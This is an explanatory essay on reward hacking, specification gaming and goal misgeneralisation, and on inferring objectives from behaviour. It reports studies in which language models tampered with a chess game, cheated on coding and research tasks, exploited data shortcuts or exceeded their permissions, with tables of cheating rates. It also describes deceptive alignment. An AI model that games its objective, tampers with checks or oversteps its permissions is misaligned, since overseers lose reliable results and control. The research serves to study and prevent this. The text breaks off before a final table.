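A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the proxy ranks some policy π above a policy π′ that is better under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

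"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if each policy the robot could follow always cleans the same set of rooms. Switching to a policy with a higher reward means cleaning at least one more of the two rooms that count, and the most the owner can lose is the 1 point for the kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values at 2 points.

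The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose at random. If it cleans each room on half of all days, it can expect 1 point a day from the proxy and 1.5 points of true reward. If it switches to cleaning the attic on 60% of days and the kitchen on 30%, the proxy rises to 1.1 and the true reward falls to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some trade of this kind is almost always available. Across all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every policy the same total, so it can't guide training.

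The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight these frequencies in really different ways, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. For the robot, the change was doing a little more in the attic and much less in the kitchen. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible among them.

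The result also applies to chess. If AlphaZero's designers had also wanted short games, a reward of +1 for every win would have been hackable, since a policy could win slightly more often by playing much longer games.

Safe proxies do exist if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot could at first. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any list with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the action frequencies of the listed policies do not all lie on a straight line. If they do, a reward that isn't constant can only rank the policies in one order or the reverse.

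*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition of a safe proxy is far too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to come across the pair. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one. This makes the rewards hackable, but it doesn't show that the proxy is unsafe for training a robot to wash dishes.

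The theorem rules out a general guarantee against reward hacking, but it does not imply that any particular system will exploit its reward. Whether one does also depends on what training can find, and as late as 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice.

### Language models at the chessboard

The CoastRunners agent had no information about what a race is, so it could not detect that its behaviour was not what was intended. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about chess and fair play. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked seven of them to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could do by playing well.

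Unlike an ordinary chess program, these models could do more than output moves. In some trials they interfered with the game itself instead of trying to outplay the engine. TIME reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. The other five models, which included OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini, did not try it unless the researchers gave them hints.

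In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". That is an accurate reading of the written objective, and a person who had read the objective as literally would have been less surprised.

The percentages are approximate. Palisade had seen higher rates from o1-preview in preliminary tests but left those results out because the rates later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's guardrails. Researchers also couldn't give R1 as much time to think because demand for it was heavy during the study, so its success rate may be too low.

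OpenAI trained its racing boat on the score it exploited, whereas Palisade gave its models an instruction and no reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, makes the same point about METR's own tests. It treats cheating in those tests as evidence of a habit that earned reward in training and carried over to similar tasks.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning produces specification gaming. It compares four pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that developers had trained to reason. The reasoning version gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% on non-coding tasks and by 301% on coding tasks, which make up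 much of this training.

Part of the rise in cheating may come from the newer models' greater skill, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at them. The researchers also can't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

### How often does it happen?

Measured rates of cheating vary widely by task. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks it cheated more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the entire scoring program in the research tasks, which made the program easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try.

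*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower figures, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used eight settings, including a sales job in which a model could reach its quota only by recording a sale that didn't count. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

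A newer test produced far higher rates. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven AI agents to build models that predict values in a table of data. The data contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test and was useless on a hidden one. On two of the three tasks the agents could also make honest progress, and on the third there was nothing to learn. Two language models judged each run, and a third from a different developer gave a similar overall rate. Half of the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts:

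| Agent | Runs judged as reward hacking, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 46.8%.

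Across both conditions, the agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. An observer who knew about the shortcut and expected every agent to maximise the public score would have been wrong in the other 42.9%. The same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks with the same structure. The specified objective predicted the trained boat's behaviour much better than a written score predicts a language model's, probably because the language model's training also rewarded other things, such as following instructions.

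The rates also don't carry over well from one test to another. Claude models had the lowest rates in two of these studies, but later Claude models had the highest in *BAITBENCH*. The tests involve different kinds of exploit, and using a pattern in the data may look more like ordinary modelling than tampering with a test does.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers' system cards, which describe how they tested a model, have since reported some improvement. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases on coding problems with no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card.

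In September 2026 OpenAI reported on a related failure, in which a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. That caution seems right, given how much the rates vary between tests.

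### Were the instructions just unclear?

Some of these cases may be misunderstandings. A person told only to beat a chess engine might reasonably wonder whether tricks were allowed, and METR accepts that models could interpret its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered yes when METR asked it afterwards whether its actions had matched the user's intentions.

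METR also found runs that it couldn't classify with confidence. In some, the model tried to read an answer key that didn't exist. In others, it used operations that the task had forbidden, but it may have forgotten the rule. The objection also applies to the first column of the table above, since the agents' instructions were to optimise the public score.

Clear instructions remove the behaviour in some settings but not in others, which suggests that unclear instructions are not the whole explanation. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models explicitly not to record invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero. A similar instruction made much less difference in their coding tasks, where one of the tests required a wrong answer. They acknowledge that they may have missed ambiguities in their settings, but argue that the intended behaviour can't have been very hard to work out, because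 at least one model had a low rate in most of the settings.

Explicit rules had mixed results elsewhere. In *BAITBENCH*, the rule lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat on the impossible coding problems cut its rate from 37.5% to 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6, a similar instruction on impossible computer tasks coincided with a rise from 24.0% to 31.6%.

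METR tried four additions to the prompt on one task, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

The models often recognise the problem, too. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. In *BAITBENCH*, six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut or its flaws in at least 88% of the runs where both judges found cheating. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for those runs, because the models had enough information to identify the intended objective and still pursued the written score.

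## Can a correct reward teach the wrong goal?

The racing boat circled in its lagoon because the score rewarded circling. But even a reward that is correct in every training situation can leave a system pursuing a different goal, if that goal would have earned the same reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the door, or it might go just as skilfully to the red objects.

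### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about trained systems that are optimisers, meaning that they search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective they represent internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

Training is an optimiser, since it searches through settings of the weights. If it finds a network that also searches, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective guiding its search the mesa-objective. The programmers write the specified objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. Training chooses the weights θ as follows, if the network is a perfect optimiser:

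θ* = argmax_θ E[*O*_specified(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)]

The first part scores only the policy π_θ, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy in training get the same score.

The paper illustrates this with cleaning robots. A robot that optimises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well until it has a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. One that optimises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will also clean well until it comes across a potted plant and can vacuum up the soil. A third tries to minimise the amount of matter in existence. It cleans because its model of the world wrongly implies that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop if that model became more accurate. The paper also describes deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser pursues the specified objective during training only as a means to some other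 end.

These are thought experiments. Testing them directly would require finding a search and its objective inside a network, and even the well-studied Sokoban network has at most a crude way of evaluating its plans. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made a broader version of the idea testable in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by dropping the requirement of an internal search. They asked only whether an agent keeps its skills in new situations while appearing to optimise a different reward.

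### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the far left and avoids obstacles to collect a coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had designed it to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the far right, so in training an agent would receive the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to get to the end.

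Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Unlike the boat, they scored badly on their specified objective.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and doing so in more levels reduced the misses further.

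"Get to the end" could mean "move right" or "move to the wall", because the coin had always been next to a wall. To distinguish the two, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's network has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. Training uses the critic's predictions to adjust the actor. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. In levels with the permeable wall, its prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor kept going, but if it had learned to go where the critic's prediction was highest, it would have stopped there or come back. The two parts had learned different substitutes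 for the coin, so an actor might still go wrong even if its critic had learned the right goal.

### Corners, colours and keys

In a second experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway.

They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a small area around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged the area. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Going to the corner no longer earned the full reward in these mazes, so a perfect match between the two goals can't fully explain why the agents relied on location. But an agent that went to the corner would still end up near the cheese, so these mazes separate the two goals less sharply than mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

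Another maze agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. Nothing in training had shown whether the colour or the shape mattered. Whether the agent's choice counts as a failure depends on the intended objective, since a designer who wanted yellow things would call it a success.

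In the last experiment, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. The researchers suggest that the agent may learn to pursue keys more easily because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward.

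### How to define a wrong goal

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal, we need a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from acting aimlessly. Langosco and colleagues took theirs from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which uses probabilities to formalise two of Dennett's stances. An observer can describe any system as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by what it optimises. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is much easier to describe as trying to win at Go than by listing its weights, even when it runs without a search. A system can therefore be an "agent" in this sense without being an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

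The definition compares the two descriptions:

1. List the objectives *R* that the system might have, and give each a prior probability η(*R*). For each one, work out how likely a system pursuing it would be to take the observed path τ. The weighted sum is the agent mixture, *p*_agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).
2. Do the same for a list of devices *d*, which gives the device mixture, *p*_dev(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).
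3. The system shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new situations and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average over its paths.
4. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each behavioural objective in light of the path: η(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).

In an example with invented numbers, a mouse makes six moves through a maze, with four possible directions at each step, and ends in the corner without the cheese. Suppose that a system with an objective makes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30, and that a device follows its rule just as reliably. All six moves are the best ones for reaching the corner, but only the first two are also the best for reaching the cheese.

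| Description | Probability of the path |
|---|---|
| Objective: reach the corner | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 |
| Objective: reach the cheese | 0.9² × (1/30)⁴ ≈ 0.000001 |
| Device: move at random | 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.00024 |
| Device: follow the left-hand wall (fits three moves) | 0.9³ × (1/30)³ ≈ 0.00003 |

With equal priors within each pair, the path has a probability of about 0.27 under the agent mixture and about 0.00014 under the device mixture, a ratio of nearly 2,000. The mouse also got no cheese, so this counts as goal misgeneralisation. The posterior puts almost all the probability on the corner.

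The answer depends on what the observer lists. Suppose we add a third device, "go up or right whenever possible", that happens to fit all six moves. The device mixture rises to 0.18, and if agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is an agent falls to 60%.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths they generated by rule in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the old goal location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. They didn't compute the mixtures for the trained CoinRun or maze networks, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The claim that those networks had a wrong goal is based on observing their behaviour.

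### Outside reinforcement learning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that isn't limited to reinforcement learning and doesn't require a goal inside the system. Under this definition, the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well.

One example is Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Researchers showed it worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked for the value of 6. In another, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert that knew the order. When a partner that used the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward.

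*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, similar to the coin one but with language models. The models were trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They were rewarded only for correct answers. On 135 new problems with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. A copy trained on shuffled options got 82% right.

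Some models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B often reasoned its way to the correct number and then chose a different option, usually A. It is unclear how often this happened. A check that searched the reasoning for the right number put the figure at 19% of problems, while another language model, acting as judge, put it at 66%. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone didn't determine which models were susceptible.

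The habit also spread to other subjects and was sometimes hard to remove. After further training on shuffled maths problems, two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions about subjects such as biology and management.

### Can better training prevent it?

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct an agent's goal without rewarding it in the new levels. An ordinary agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving or jumping right and ignored the coin. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

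Their method, ACE, used images from 50 of the new levels to produce two guesses at the reward, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person picked the first. After further training in the new levels with that guess as its reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. A version that pursued the average of both guesses, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. ACE is proprietary. It also had access to the kind of level the researchers tested it on, so the result doesn't show that an agent could extend its goal correctly to situations nobody had anticipated.

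Adding a few varied levels, as in the 2% experiment, isn't always enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a theorem about levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average score is within 0.01 of the best. If the goals conflict in only 1% of levels, a policy that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may accept it.

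Their alternative uses regret, the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible will also score close to the best possible in any mixture of the levels.

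The method helped in tests but didn't always work. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of three maze games until the goals conflicted in about 10% of levels. In the third game, 1% was enough. The most advanced adversary prevented the problem in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it had to be given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that designers can produce the rare levels and that their reward is correct in them.

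Without such levels, good behaviour in training can't show which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two sufficiently different goals may produce an agent that optimises the wrong one elsewhere. In its example, designers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and they also want it to catch errors too subtle for human evaluators.

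### Which goal will it be?

An ambiguous reward doesn't make the outcome random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some of them with a second target after the first. They then tested each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

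To test whether the choices were consistent, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent. As with chess ratings, the gap between two scores gives the probability that the agent will choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects.

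Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to their convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even for features the second target didn't have.

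Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It gives each colour and shape a value, raises the values of the target's features at each stage, and lets some features gain value faster than others. A version fitted only to agents with one target also predicted the preferences of agents with two, and did so better than the alternatives they tried. This is encouraging, but the mazes were small, with a handful of colours and shapes, and they trained only one agent for each training history.

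### Is "wrong goal" a new name for an old problem?

An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them relies on a misleading feature, but people don't usually say it has the goal of finding grass. Perhaps the CoinRun agent also relies on a feature that was correlated with reward during training, and calling this a "goal" makes it sound more dramatic without explaining anything more.

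The objection is right about the cause. Langosco and colleagues accept that the failures they observed resemble those of classifiers that rely on unreliable features, and they say their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisers. None of these experiments shows that an agent represents the wrong goal internally.

For some systems, the objection is also right about the description. "Always choose A" fully describes what the worst-affected language models learned. Mishra and colleagues gave one of them a choice between a harmful act and honest work, and it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. Calling this a goal wouldn't help anyone predict the next answer. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. Their method strongly favours that simple rule over the description that the system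 wants to avoid walls.

The maze agent that went to the corner is harder to describe this way. Every maze has a different layout, and the route to the upper right corner may start down or left. A device that went up or right whenever it could would get stuck in dead ends, but the agent found its way to the corner. If we know that it goes to the corner, we can predict where it will end up in a new maze, which we couldn't do from just a list of the features it responds to. The case for a goal is weaker in CoinRun, where nearly every route leads right and "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" describes the behaviour about as well as a goal does.

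Even when it is useful to describe an agent as having a goal, it may have more than one. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn and colleagues, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and often for no apparent reason chose one over another. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues. If so, an observer who correctly identifies an agent's goal in one maze could still be wrong about its goal in the next.

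## Can an objective be worked out from behaviour?

Langosco and colleagues worked out what their maze agent was pursuing by watching where it went. Inverse reinforcement learning turns this kind of inference into the mathematical problem of finding a reward that would explain a given policy. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the problem is to find a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

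### Many rewards fit one policy

An agent can choose at every step between a left room and a right room, and it always goes to the right room and stays there. If it is acting optimally, the reward in the right room must be at least as high as in the left, but that is all an observer learns. The rewards could be 0 for left and 1 for right, or 0 and 50. They could even both be 3, because an agent that gets the same reward in both rooms loses nothing by going right.

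Ng and Russell's theorem covers the general case. Let *P*_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy π, and let *P*ₐ be the same table for an agent that always takes action *a*. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount on later rewards. Then π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*_π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

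where *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* is the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward to expect from there under the policy. The condition therefore requires that taking some other action once, and then going back to the policy, never does better than following the policy throughout. Many rewards usually meet all these conditions, and a reward of zero everywhere always does.

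Amin and Singh (2016) argue in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The difference is only one of units, like dollars and cents. This assumes that the agent collects reward forever. If an episode can end, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change behaviour, which is why Sokoban's penalty of 0.1 a step favours quick solutions. Amin and Singh also set aside the constant reward, because every behaviour is optimal under it.

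The important ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In one example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes a shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y* a little and pass through *y* whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11, then it must value *y*, and the distances show roughly how much.

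Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, the number of environments needed to work out an agent's rewards grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The experimenter first gives the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best state is left, then finds the worst state the same way. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

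Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes where the best square was worth 10 and most were worth nothing. They tried a standard method of inferring these values from behaviour in a single maze, using many combinations of layout and settings. Even the best combination misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

### A planner and a reward

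Amin and Singh's method works only if the agent always makes the best choice for its reward. Neither people nor KataGo always do. An observer who assumed that KataGo played optimally in the games it lost to the ring attack would have to conclude that its objective was to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They split an agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, and the observer has to find the right pair.

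They prove that for every policy π and every reward *R*, some planner *p* produces π when given *R*. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π, so *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*.

More observation can't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Conversely, someone who knows only *R* can't predict the policy, since any policy is possible under some planner.

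Armstrong and Mindermann list three pairs that fit any policy and explain nothing:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π would take, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π would take, 0 for any other |

In the first, the agent has no objective and simply follows π. In the others, it is rewarded or punished for doing what π does.

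### The chess program that wants to lose

Even the sensible explanation has an alternative that fits the same behaviour. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats each reward as *p* would treat its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so (−*p*, −*R*) fits any policy that (*p*, *R*) fits.

Suppose a strong chess program has three possible moves, which give it a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. If its objective is to win and it chooses the move that serves that objective best, it rates the moves 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and picks the highest. If its objective is to lose but it always chooses the move that serves that objective worst, it rates them −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, picks the lowest, and plays the same move. Reversing both the objective and the rule for choosing leaves the move unchanged in every chess position, so the program's play can't show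 which description is correct.

For forecasting a chess program's moves, the two descriptions seem to be the same one in different notation. A programmer could store wins as −1 and have the program pick the lowest number, and nobody would say that its objective was to lose.

The choice matters when someone wants to act on the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann consider machines that infer what a person wants and then help them get it. A machine that inferred the exact opposite of what the person wants would work against them as hard as it could. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that no policy is safe for a machine with no idea which reward is right. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward.

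### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A scientist faced with many theories that fit the data would normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Their argument that this doesn't help goes as follows:

1. From any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, a program can produce π by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a few extra instructions, so *K*(π) can't be much larger than *K*(*p*, *R*).
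2. From π, a program can build each of the three empty pairs in the table with a few more instructions.
3. So the complexity of each empty pair is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*, where *c* is small, for every pair that fits, including the simplest one.
4. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes two minus signs, so the complexities of these two pairs are also within *c* of each other.

The size of *c* depends on the programming language. One could even invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, so the proof covers only languages that can express these steps briefly.

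Simplicity still fails to identify the right pair if we count running time as well as length, because the planner that ignores its reward is as fast as the policy itself. One could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three empty pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other contrived pairs to meet the requirement.

They also conjecture that for people, the sensible pair is much more complex than the empty ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they will pay for wine less. This part is less convincing, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The shortest description of a chess engine's moves is presumably the rules, a search and the aim of winning, which is far shorter than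 a list of moves for every position. An empty pair would have to contain that description and add a little to it. A strict preference for the shortest pair might then rule out the empty ones, though it still wouldn't settle the sign of the objective. The margin would be only a few instructions, and a change of programming language could reverse it.

### What can narrow the choice

People often agree about each other's aims, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity. They share beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For a chess program that beats grandmasters, it is enough to assume that the program isn't failing at everything it attempts.

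The calculation for the mouse in the maze made a similar assumption, because it listed only objectives that the mouse would pursue competently. It left out the possibility that the mouse wanted to avoid the corner but chose the worst move for that aim, just as reliably as a competent mouse would choose the best. This would have scored exactly the same as wanting to reach the corner and pursuing that competently. Leaving it out was reasonable, but the mouse's behaviour gave no grounds for doing so.

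Many methods assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. This works when the mistakes are random. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, these methods tend to treat the mistake as a preference.

Evidence about the mechanism can also help identify an objective. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two motives that are opposites in this hand. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

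Suppose Alice is a program with two possible versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. Someone reading the code could tell the motives apart, even though both versions make the same move in this hand. Unlike the two chess descriptions, these versions also involve different beliefs, so her play in other hands could distinguish them too, for example if she had seen Bob's cards.

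Reading the code helps only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Such labels are usually accurate in a program that people wrote, but a trained network has no labels.

### When the objective is known and the beliefs are hidden

An observer who knows an agent's objective, and knows that the agent pursues it perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that act as though guided by a model of cause and effect. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of each of its actions in the training environment. The observer also sees those effects, but can't see the agent's model.

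In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI then has to treat people who take another drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the results for treatment A and then treatment B, with 1 for recovery, under two models that the AI might have learned:

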